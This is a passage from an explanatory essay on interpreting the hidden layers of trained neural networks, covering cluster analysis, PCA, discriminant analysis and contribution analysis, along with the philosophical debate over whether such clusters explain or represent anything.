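| Scaling, two dimensions | 0.82 |
| Scaling, three dimensions | 0.88 |

Given the 0.82, Bullinaria seems to have been a little too harsh when he said that clustering nearly equal distances made little sense. The differences among the 2,080 distances between the 65 points were small, but many were systematic. If they had been only noise, a flat map probably couldn't have reproduced the order of the distances so well.

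Scaling also worked better than PCA for individual words, with a correlation of 0.90 against 0.83. The exceptions still caused problems, but they appeared more often at the edges of clusters, as near as possible to the clusters of similarly spelled regular words. With more points, the fit got worse, and words that were close together in a tree could be far apart on the map. Bullinaria warned against drawing detailed conclusions from such maps, because a reader can't tell which information the map has lost.

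### Directions that separate any two groups

Clustering, PCA and scaling all work without being told what the network's outputs mean. Discriminant analysis uses labels. The analyst assigns each activation vector to a group, here long "i" or short "i", and the procedure finds the direction that best separates the groups. Along any direction, the total variance S is the sum of two parts:

S = B + W

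The procedure chooses the direction with the largest B/S, where B is the variance between the group averages, W is the variance within the groups, and S = B + W. The ratio is 1 when all the members of each group fall on a single point, and 0 when the two averages coincide.

Bullinaria ran the analysis with the true labels and then with random ones. The last column below gives the value expected by chance, with random labels. With two groups, the largest B/S equals the R² of a regression that predicts the labels from the hidden activities. The chance value is therefore the number of hidden units divided by one less than the number of points, up to a limit of 1.

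| Points | Labels | B/S | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | true | 1.0000 | 1 |
| 160 | random | 1.0000 | 1 |
| 511 | true | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 511 | random | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 14,766 | true | 0.83 | 0.02 |

The perfect score is uninformative with only 160 points, because the procedure can nearly always fit that many exactly, whatever their labels. Placing every member of one group at 1 and every member of the other at −1 requires solving 160 equations, and the procedure has 301 adjustable numbers, one for each of the 300 hidden units and one for the threshold.

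The 511 points were all the occurrences of the two sounds in the training words. The score of 0.98 is well above chance, but the direction failed on new words that the network pronounced correctly. Bullinaria therefore generated 14,766 real and made-up words by combining consonants and "i" spellings. The score fell to 0.83 and the two groups overlapped, with 2,454 long-vowel items and 3,828 short-vowel items in the shared range.

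Bullinaria then adjusted the direction in small steps until all 14,766 items were on the correct side. This direction was still wrong, because the items nearest the boundary should have had the least decisive outputs, but distance from the boundary correlated very poorly with decisiveness. In his 1994 conference paper, he reported that the same adjustment could also separate the training points into random groups.

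That result is to be expected from a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Under the theorem, the probability that a flat boundary can separate n randomly labelled points in d dimensions equals the probability of getting at most d heads in n − 1 coin tosses. For 511 points and 300 dimensions, this is the probability of at most 300 heads in 510 tosses, which is above 99.99%. For 30 dimensions it is practically zero, and Bullinaria could not separate the random groups when the network had 30 hidden units.

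Repeating the analysis with random labels shows how easily it finds a separation that isn't there, which analyzing an untrained network does not show. Bullinaria's network needed this check because it had many more hidden units than the task required, which left plenty of irrelevant variation from which the procedure could produce a separation.

### Variance and use

Bullinaria thought the main problem with PCA and scaling was that they ignored the output weights, as clustering does too. All three treat a difference in hidden activity as equally important in every direction, but the output units respond much more to some directions than to others. His network had 300 hidden units and 76 output units, so at least 224 independent directions in the hidden layer had no effect on the output.

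A principal component with 90% of the variance can have no effect on the output, and a cluster tree can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose two hidden units respond to four inputs, and the output unit has a weight of 0 from unit 1, a weight of 40 from unit 2 and a threshold of 20:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total input to output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | −4 | 0.02 |
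| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | −4 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.98 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.98 |

Unit 1 has a variance of 0.09 and unit 2 has a variance of 0.01, so the first principal component lies along unit 1, which does not affect the output. A and C are 0.2 apart, as are B and D, while A and B are 0.6 apart. The cluster tree therefore pairs A with C and B with D, and each pair contains one input with an output near 0 and one with an output near 1.

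Unit 2 could also vary three times as much, between 0.2 and 0.8, without changing any output if its weight and the threshold were a third as large. Its share of the variance would then rise from 10% to 50%. We therefore can't judge how much the network uses a hidden unit from its variance unless we also know the weights.

"Give" and "gibe" are probably a similar case. Their hidden patterns can be close in nearly every direction, provided they differ enough in the one direction that determines whether the vowel is long or short.

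### Projecting onto the output weights

The simplest remedy is to plot what the output units receive. For output unit j, this is

zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢhᵢ − θⱼ

where hᵢ is the activity of hidden unit i, wⱼᵢ is its weight to the output unit and θⱼ is the threshold. The output is just zⱼ after the S-shaped function, so the two always have the same rank order. Each phoneme provides one direction in the hidden layer. The 38 directions were nearly at right angles to each other, with a mean angle of 84 degrees.

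Bullinaria plotted the values for long "i" against those for short "i". All the words, including the exceptions, were now on the correct side of the boundary. Those closest to it were mostly exceptions such as "pint", regular words with irregular neighbours such as "hive", and words with two pronunciations such as "wind".

B/S was 0.72 along the direction that distinguishes the two sounds, lower than the 0.83 along the best discriminant direction. Discriminant analysis favors directions along which the groups are tight, but training did not require the network to form tight groups. Summed inputs of 5 and 15 give outputs of 0.993 and almost exactly 1, so words can be far apart on the correct side of the boundary without any noticeable error.

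Bullinaria also measured the angles between this direction and the two he had found earlier:

| Hidden units | Discriminant analysis | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 113° | 63° |
| 30 | 24° | 3° |

A direction 63 degrees from the one the network uses has only about a fifth of its squared length along that direction, compared with more than 99% at 3 degrees. Separating the groups perfectly therefore led to nearly the right direction in the small network, but not in the large one.

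The plots also helped predict how quickly people read words aloud. If a word's distance from the boundary determines how quickly the output builds up, people should be slowest with rare irregular words, faster with rare regular words that have irregular neighbours, and faster still with consistent ones. Bullinaria reported that these predictions broadly agreed with experiments.

To simulate brain damage, he multiplied all the weights and thresholds by a factor below 1. As this factor shrank, the hidden activities moved toward 0.5 and the points on the plot drifted in roughly the same direction. Those nearest the boundary tended to cross it first. The network therefore lost rare exceptions before regular words and began to pronounce the exceptions by the usual rules, as people with surface dyslexia do. Four other kinds of damage had similar effects. A cluster tree that put "pint" in the wrong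 cluster even before the damage couldn't have shown why this happened.

The method was easy to apply because the network had one hidden layer and one output unit for each phoneme in each set. NETtalk's original code spread each phoneme over several output units, so an analyst would have to combine their weights. In a simple recurrent network, the method would miss directions that affect only later outputs. The agreement with the outputs is also automatic, so it isn't evidence of how the hidden layer computed the pronunciation.

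### Multiplying activity by weight

Another remedy is to include the weights but keep the hidden units separate. In 1989 Sanger introduced contribution analysis, which Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, describe and extend. The contribution of hidden unit i to output unit j is

cⱼᵢ = wⱼᵢhᵢ × (2tⱼ − 1)

where tⱼ is the target, either 0 or 1. The last factor is 1 or −1, so a positive contribution always pushes the output toward its target. In the example above, unit 1 contributes nothing, and unit 2's contributions differ in size by 8 between the two kinds of input. They still differ by 8 if unit 2 varies three times as much and has a third of the weight.

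Sanger applied contribution analysis to a small version of NETtalk. The contributions form a three-dimensional table of output units, hidden units and inputs, and he ran PCA on one slice at a time. A slice for one output unit shows how the hidden units jointly produce that output, and a slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs it helps to produce.

Shultz and Elman adapted the method to networks in which the inputs also connect directly to the outputs, so that hidden activity explains only part of the output. One of their tasks was to decide which of two interlocking spirals a point belonged to. The networks learned the task, but the components didn't distinguish each point (x, y) on one spiral from its mirror image (−x, −y) on the other. Shultz and Elman suspected that multiplying by the sign of the target had hidden the difference.

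Removing that factor left a problem that Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, traced to the use of correlations. A correlation divides each variable by its standard deviation. For a contribution wh, the standard deviation is |w| times that of h, so the division leaves only the sign of the weight. It cancels the weight's size, which contributions were supposed to add to the analysis.

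Using covariances instead, Shultz and colleagues found two components that together separated all but 11 of the 97 points on each spiral. These two accounted for 20.7% and 9.8% of the variance. The largest component accounted for 40.7% and mainly followed the x coordinate of the input.

Analyzing contributions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the output unit responds to the sum of its contributions, and large contributions can cancel. Suppose two hidden units contribute 3z + y/2 and −3z + y/2, where z and y are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The total is y, but the first principal component, which depends only on z, accounts for 97% of the variance.

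Researchers still analyze the contributions of hidden units. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders instead of PCA to these contributions, to find small groups of units that drive the output together.

Bullinaria used contributions to measure how much a network depends on individual units. If one contribution is larger than the total, removing it reverses the output. In a simple test model with the smallest workable hidden layer, every input depended on at least one such contribution, but with more than 150 hidden units, no input did. The spare units that make discriminant analysis unreliable also protect the network from damage, so using a smaller network would defeat the purpose of his model.

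### Easy features take up more variance

The example with two hidden units had hand-picked weights. To see whether training produces the same mismatch, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several unrelated features of the same input (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*). In their basic experiment, the input was 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether four others contained an odd number of 1s. Each feature had its own output unit, and the network learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs.

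Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters that corresponded to the easy feature. With only those two components, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to exceed chance on the hard feature. Training on more easy features pushed the hard one into later components.

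The network still used the low-variance feature. Moving the hidden state along either feature's direction reversed the network's answer for that feature and left its answer for the other unchanged, except after very large moves. The hard feature needed a smaller move, as we would expect if its direction had less variance but the same effect on the output.

The gap arose partly because networks learn easy features sooner, and training on the hard feature first narrowed it. The rest of the gap seemed to come from the many ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two digits is 1 through different intermediate steps, each with its own pattern of hidden activity. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted all the variance related to its four digits.

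Features present in only 10% of the inputs also accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. This is partly because a binary feature with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. A rare feature would therefore account for less variance even if the hidden units responded to it just as strongly.

The easy feature also shows why an untrained control is useful. Lampinen and colleagues could decode it from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The feature's variance grew during training, even after the network had mastered it.

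These results fit Bullinaria's network. The middle letter is usually enough to tell a vowel from a consonant, and this distinction affects every window. Pronouncing "give" correctly requires several letters at once and involves a pattern found in only a few words. We would therefore expect the vowel-consonant distinction to dominate a tree or plot even if the network learned to pronounce "give" equally well.

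Easy features can make different networks look more alike than they are. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by the distances between their hidden states and found that two networks that had both learned odd-or-even features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that had learned only easy features. Agreement between cluster trees from several networks may therefore reflect only the easiest features the networks learned.

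The bias is too inconsistent to correct with a simple formula. In some image networks, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although shape was harder to learn. In some of the simpler networks, a common method of preventing overfitting slightly reversed the bias by the end of training.

Lampinen and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that ignoring variance altogether wouldn't help either, because all but two of the dimensions in their simple network's last hidden layer had no effect on its answers. Intervening on the hidden state can confirm that a direction matters, but the analyst has to find the direction first. Lampinen and colleagues could look for the hard feature because they had designed the task, and Bullinaria could spot the misplaced words because he already knew how to pronounce them.

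## Whether a cluster explains what the network does

A cluster tree may not explain a network's behaviour even if it correctly shows which hidden states lie close together, an untrained control shows that training brought them together, and the groups match categories that people recognize. This is because the network computes its outputs from weights and activities, and the tree plays no part in that computation. In the 1990s, philosophers and psychologists disagreed about whether such a tree explained the network or was only a convenient description for the analyst.

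### Training first and theory afterwards

Hanson and Burr (1990), in *What connectionist models learn*, thought that the point of building networks was to analyze them after training. They believed the unique strength of connectionist models was that researchers could use them to explore how learning and representation affect each other, rather than distributed representation, the absence of explicit rules or the comparison with the brain. Their two main examples were NETtalk and PARSNIP, a network that learned to recognize sequences of word classes, such as nouns and verbs, from real sentences.

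The philosopher Andy Clark gave these analyses a larger role. Cognitive scientists often begin with a competence theory, which describes the abstract structure of a solution to a problem but not the procedure that carries it out. A grammar is the usual example. Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, noted that classical work expects a person's processing to depend on explicit or tacit knowledge of such a theory. Researchers therefore look for the theory before the mechanism.

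Clark's 1993 book *Associative Engines* reversed this order, according to a review by the psychologist Christopher Green (1994). The researcher starts with examples of the behaviour, trains a network to reproduce them, and then uses cluster analysis or PCA to work out the principles that describe what the network does. Thornton quotes Clark's view that a fully interpreted cluster analysis is "the nearest connectionist analogue to a classical competence theory".

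On this view, Thornton's objection that counting words can produce a tree like Elman's matters less. A competence theory is supposed to leave out the mechanism, so Clark could accept that one tree describes both a network and a word-counting program. He would still need to show that the network's behaviour follows the categories in the tree, which a match between the tree and the training text doesn't establish.

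*What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* quotes the psychologist Michael McCloskey, who argued in 1991 that networks nobody can interpret in detail are not theories of human cognition. Clark also thought that a trained network without an analysis was an unfinished explanation.

In *Problems of extension, representation, and computational irreducibility*, a commentary published with Hanson and Burr's article, the philosopher Patrick Suppes was sympathetic but thought their statistics gave no real understanding of how the networks worked. He wanted a precise account of "representation" in terms of isomorphism, a correspondence between two structures that preserves the relations within each. One of his examples was that a finite automaton can represent a regular grammar in the sense that it generates the same language.

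Whether the Reber grammar network with 15 hidden units represented the grammar depends on what "represent" means. The network accepted the same strings as the grammar, but its states did not correspond to the grammar's states.

Suppes also suspected that many features of a trained network are accidents, no more worth explaining than the exact order of heads and tails from a fair coin. He therefore wanted a theory of the training procedure rather than of the network it produces. The similarity of NETtalk's three trees is partial evidence against his suspicion, since the groupings persisted when the starting weights changed. His other worry, that very large networks might have no accurate description simpler than themselves, is harder to answer. If he was right, a researcher who followed Clark's order and trained such a network before looking for a theory of it would not find one.

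According to Green, Clark himself warned against treating the statistical analyses as the real explanation, because they miss important facts about how a network changes over time. Green instead asked why anyone who was not already a connectionist would assume that the underlying mechanism had to be a network.

### An output unit for red shapes

An invented network makes it easier to see what a cluster could explain. It looks at coloured shapes and has two hidden units and one output unit. Let s be 1 for a large shape and −1 for a small one, and let c run from −1 for blue to 1 for red. The hidden activities are

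h₁ = 0.5 + 0.3s + 0.1c, h₂ = 0.5 − 0.1s + 0.2c

The output unit has weights of 6 and 8 and a threshold of 7, so its total input is

z = 6h₁ + 8h₂ − 7 = s + 2.2c

The output is z after the S-shaped function, and the unit "fires" if this is above 0.5, which happens when z is positive.

| Shape | h₁ | h₂ | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Small blue | 0.1 | 0.4 | −3.2 | 0.04 |
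| Large blue | 0.7 | 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| Small red | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.77 |

Suppose all the training shapes were either large and red or small and blue, and varied slightly, with each state staying within 0.1 of the one in the table. Cluster analysis would find two compact groups with a wide gap between them, and the output unit would fire for every member of one group and none of the other.

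An analyst can also use the groups to predict the output for some new shapes. Because 6² + 8² = 10², moving the hidden state by a distance d changes z by at most 10d. The centre of the large red group has a z of 3.2, so every state within 0.32 of it makes the unit fire. Knowing only that a new shape's state is that close to the centre is enough to predict the output. But the 0.32 comes from the output weights, so the tree alone doesn't show how close a state must be.

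The prediction fails for large blue shapes. Their state is 0.45 from the centre of the large red group and 0.63 from the centre of the small blue one, so the unit should fire if it follows the nearer group, but it doesn't. Small red shapes produce the opposite error, where the unit is predicted to stay off but fires. Group membership reliably predicted the output only while size and colour varied together.

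If the analyst clusters all four kinds of shape, the tree puts the large ones in one branch and the small ones in the other, because size changes the hidden state more than colour does. The unit fires for half of each branch, so if the four kinds are equally common, knowing the branch doesn't help predict the output. The branches only sort the inputs by size, much as the clusters in Kolen's untrained network sorted strings by their last two letters.

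A cluster can explain one output and be irrelevant to another. If the network had a second output unit with a weight of 10 from the first hidden unit, no connection from the second, and a threshold of 5, its total input would be 3s + c, so it would fire for large shapes of either colour. The branches that failed to predict the first output unit's response would predict the second's perfectly, though the hidden layer would be unchanged.

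Anyone could also predict the second unit's output from the shape's size. The hidden states and output weights show that size is the property to look at, and that differences in colour won't change the output.

### Does the network use the groups?

One answer is that clusters exist only for the observer. In classical models, a program operates on symbols, so it could find and use a symbol for "red". Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that connectionist models have no such fixed representations for their operations to work on. In the shape network, the formula for z gives every output without using any groups.

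The other answer is that the groups are a property of the network and its behaviour depends on them. We can compare the two answers by building a second network whose output depends on the groups by design. It replaces each hidden state with the centre of the nearer training group before the output unit receives it. A large blue shape now produces an output of 0.96 instead of 0.23. All large red shapes produce the same output, whereas in the original network the output varies between 0.90 and 0.99 for states within 0.1 of the centre.

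The original network's output therefore depends on the hidden state's position relative to a straight line, where z is 0, and not on the groups themselves. But a group that lies well to one side of that line can still be part of a true explanation. The unit would still have fired if a large red shape had been a slightly different red, but not if the hidden state had been in the small blue group.

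Clark defended everyday talk about beliefs in a similar way. As Green recounts, Clark compared it to saying that a match lit because someone struck it. That explanation leaves out the chemistry of combustion but correctly implies that the match wouldn't have lit otherwise. "The unit fired because the state was in the large red group" can be a good explanation in the same sense, as long as the analyst has checked what happens to states outside the training groups.

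Researchers have tested whether clusters explain what real networks do. Rosenberg checked whether NETtalk's mistakes stayed within its clusters. Bullinaria used the total input to the output units instead of clusters. Hao and Linzen shifted BERT's hidden states and saw the predicted verb change.

An explanation in terms of categories may be only approximate, even when it works. "The unit fires for red shapes" is correct for all four shapes in the table, but for a reddish purple shape with c = 0.4, z is 1.88 if the shape is large and −0.12 if it is small, so size decides the output. This resembles the account that Clark attributes to Paul Smolensky and calls "Newtonian", in which a classical theory correctly describes an idealized part of a network's behaviour. The network doesn't follow the theory, explicitly or tacitly, just as the output unit here doesn't follow a rule about red.

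Clark contrasted this with a "rogue" account, in which one of two systems, or one of two aspects of a single system, does embody the knowledge in the classical theory. The version of the shape network that replaces states with group centres is a little like this, because one stage sorts shapes into categories and a later stage acts on the result.

### Is the hidden state a representation?

The philosopher William Ramsey also objected that a group of hidden states may help explain the output without being representations. He argued in 1997 that the usual reasons for treating hidden units and weights as representations were inadequate, and that connectionist explanations would lose nothing by giving up the idea. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, had already reported Ramsey's view that talk of representation in connectionism was "explanatorily idle".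 Stich didn't know whether Ramsey was right, but he complained that Clark used the word "representation" throughout *Associative Engines* without saying what he meant by it.

A network's hidden states change gradually during training, so Stich asked when the network begins to represent a pattern and whether it represents the pattern better as it becomes more accurate. He also asked when, if ever, a network misrepresents something. The last question is useful because a representation can normally be wrong, but nothing about a position in state space alone makes it correct or incorrect.

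Paul and Patricia Churchland proposed a definition of "calibrational" content in 1981. As Clark explains it in *Dealing in Futures*, a physical state has the calibrational content X if it repeatedly and reliably indicates X in the system's environment. The height of the alcohol in a thermometer indicates temperature in this way. By this definition, the first group in the shape network represents "red", but it equally represents "large", because every red shape in the training environment was large.

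This makes it unclear what would count as a mistake. The unit's output for a large blue shape is correct if the task was to detect red and wrong if the task was to detect large shapes. Neither the network nor its training can show which task was intended, because both tasks give the training shapes the same targets and so produce the same weights from the same starting weights. The standard comes from the person who chose the task. Verschure describes a related problem in expert systems, programs that imitate human specialists, in which the categories reflect the designer's experience and not the system's.

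Ramsey's objection is convincing here. Saying that the first group represents "red" adds nothing to the formula for z and doesn't help predict any output. The case for representation would be stronger if training had included all four kinds of shape. The targets would then have differed between the two tasks, and "the network learned to detect red" would help explain why its weights had these values. But that would only explain how the network got its weights, and once they are fixed, they still account for every output.

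Clark had moved some way toward Ramsey's position. In *Dealing in Futures* he predicted that representation would become "somewhat marginalized", at best one of the things cognitive science explains and no longer its foundation. He also doubted Paul Churchland's suggestion that a region in a single network might represent a familiar thought, such as a mouse eating sesame seeds. Clark thought such contents probably belong to a whole system of many networks, each handling some unfamiliar fragment of the task.

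### Knowledge in a system and knowledge to it

In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith asked what a network can do with what it has learned. Dennett's *Learning and Labeling* (1993) quotes their distinction between "knowledge in the system" and "knowledge to the system". Dennett compares a network with a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The behaviour has a clear evolutionary rationale, but the chick doesn't understand that rationale and can't apply it to anything else.

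The first output unit in the shape network distinguishes red shapes from blue ones, but the network would need new connections and more training to count the red shapes or sort them for another purpose. An analyst who has studied the hidden states and output weights can count and sort them immediately. In Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's terms, the analysis makes the network's knowledge available to the analyst but not to the network.

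Clark and Karmiloff-Smith drew their evidence from children's drawings, among other tasks. Young children learn a fluent routine for drawing a person but can't rearrange it. When older children are asked to draw a man who doesn't exist, they can leave out a leg, and later they can swap an arm and a leg. Karmiloff-Smith explained this as "representational redescription", in which the child's mind recodes the routine in a form whose parts it can handle separately. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that ordinary connectionist networks were good models of the first stage but needed some addition to reach the later ones.

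One candidate was cluster analysis performed inside the system. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, advised caution because clustering methods differ and because two moderately similar items can fall in the same main branch or in different ones depending on what else is in the set. She thought even a single tree was probably too complicated to serve as an explicit code.

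Abrahamsen also questioned whether children need a new code. A child who already has the concept of a leg could use that concept to find and skip the relevant part of the drawing routine. On her account, the child develops the ability to coordinate two existing representations.

She was more enthusiastic about another of Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's ideas, which built on a technique by Michael Mozer and Smolensky for removing a trained network's least relevant units. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith proposed keeping the original network for its existing task and trimming a copy, which would be simpler and easier to use for something else. Unlike drawing a cluster tree, this produces another working network.

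Dennett thought language supplied what was missing. A child repeats words like "hot" before understanding them, and the familiar sounds become labels that the child can recall and think about apart from the situation. He compared labeling to ticking each of thousands of shoeboxes after searching it for a key. A tick works only if it is easy to recognize and unlikely to be there by accident. By this standard, the large red group is not a label the shape network can use, because no part of the network can pick out the group separately from the states that belong to it.

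A network could have such labels if it did the clustering itself. Franklin (2005) argued that many clustering algorithms could run naturally in neural hardware, and that the clusters would give a network discrete symbols grounded in its data. Green had noted that some of Geoffrey Hinton's networks, which learn without target outputs, already performed cluster analysis and PCA to form their representations. If later units in such a network receive only the identity of the cluster, every member of a cluster must produce the same output, which an experimenter can test.
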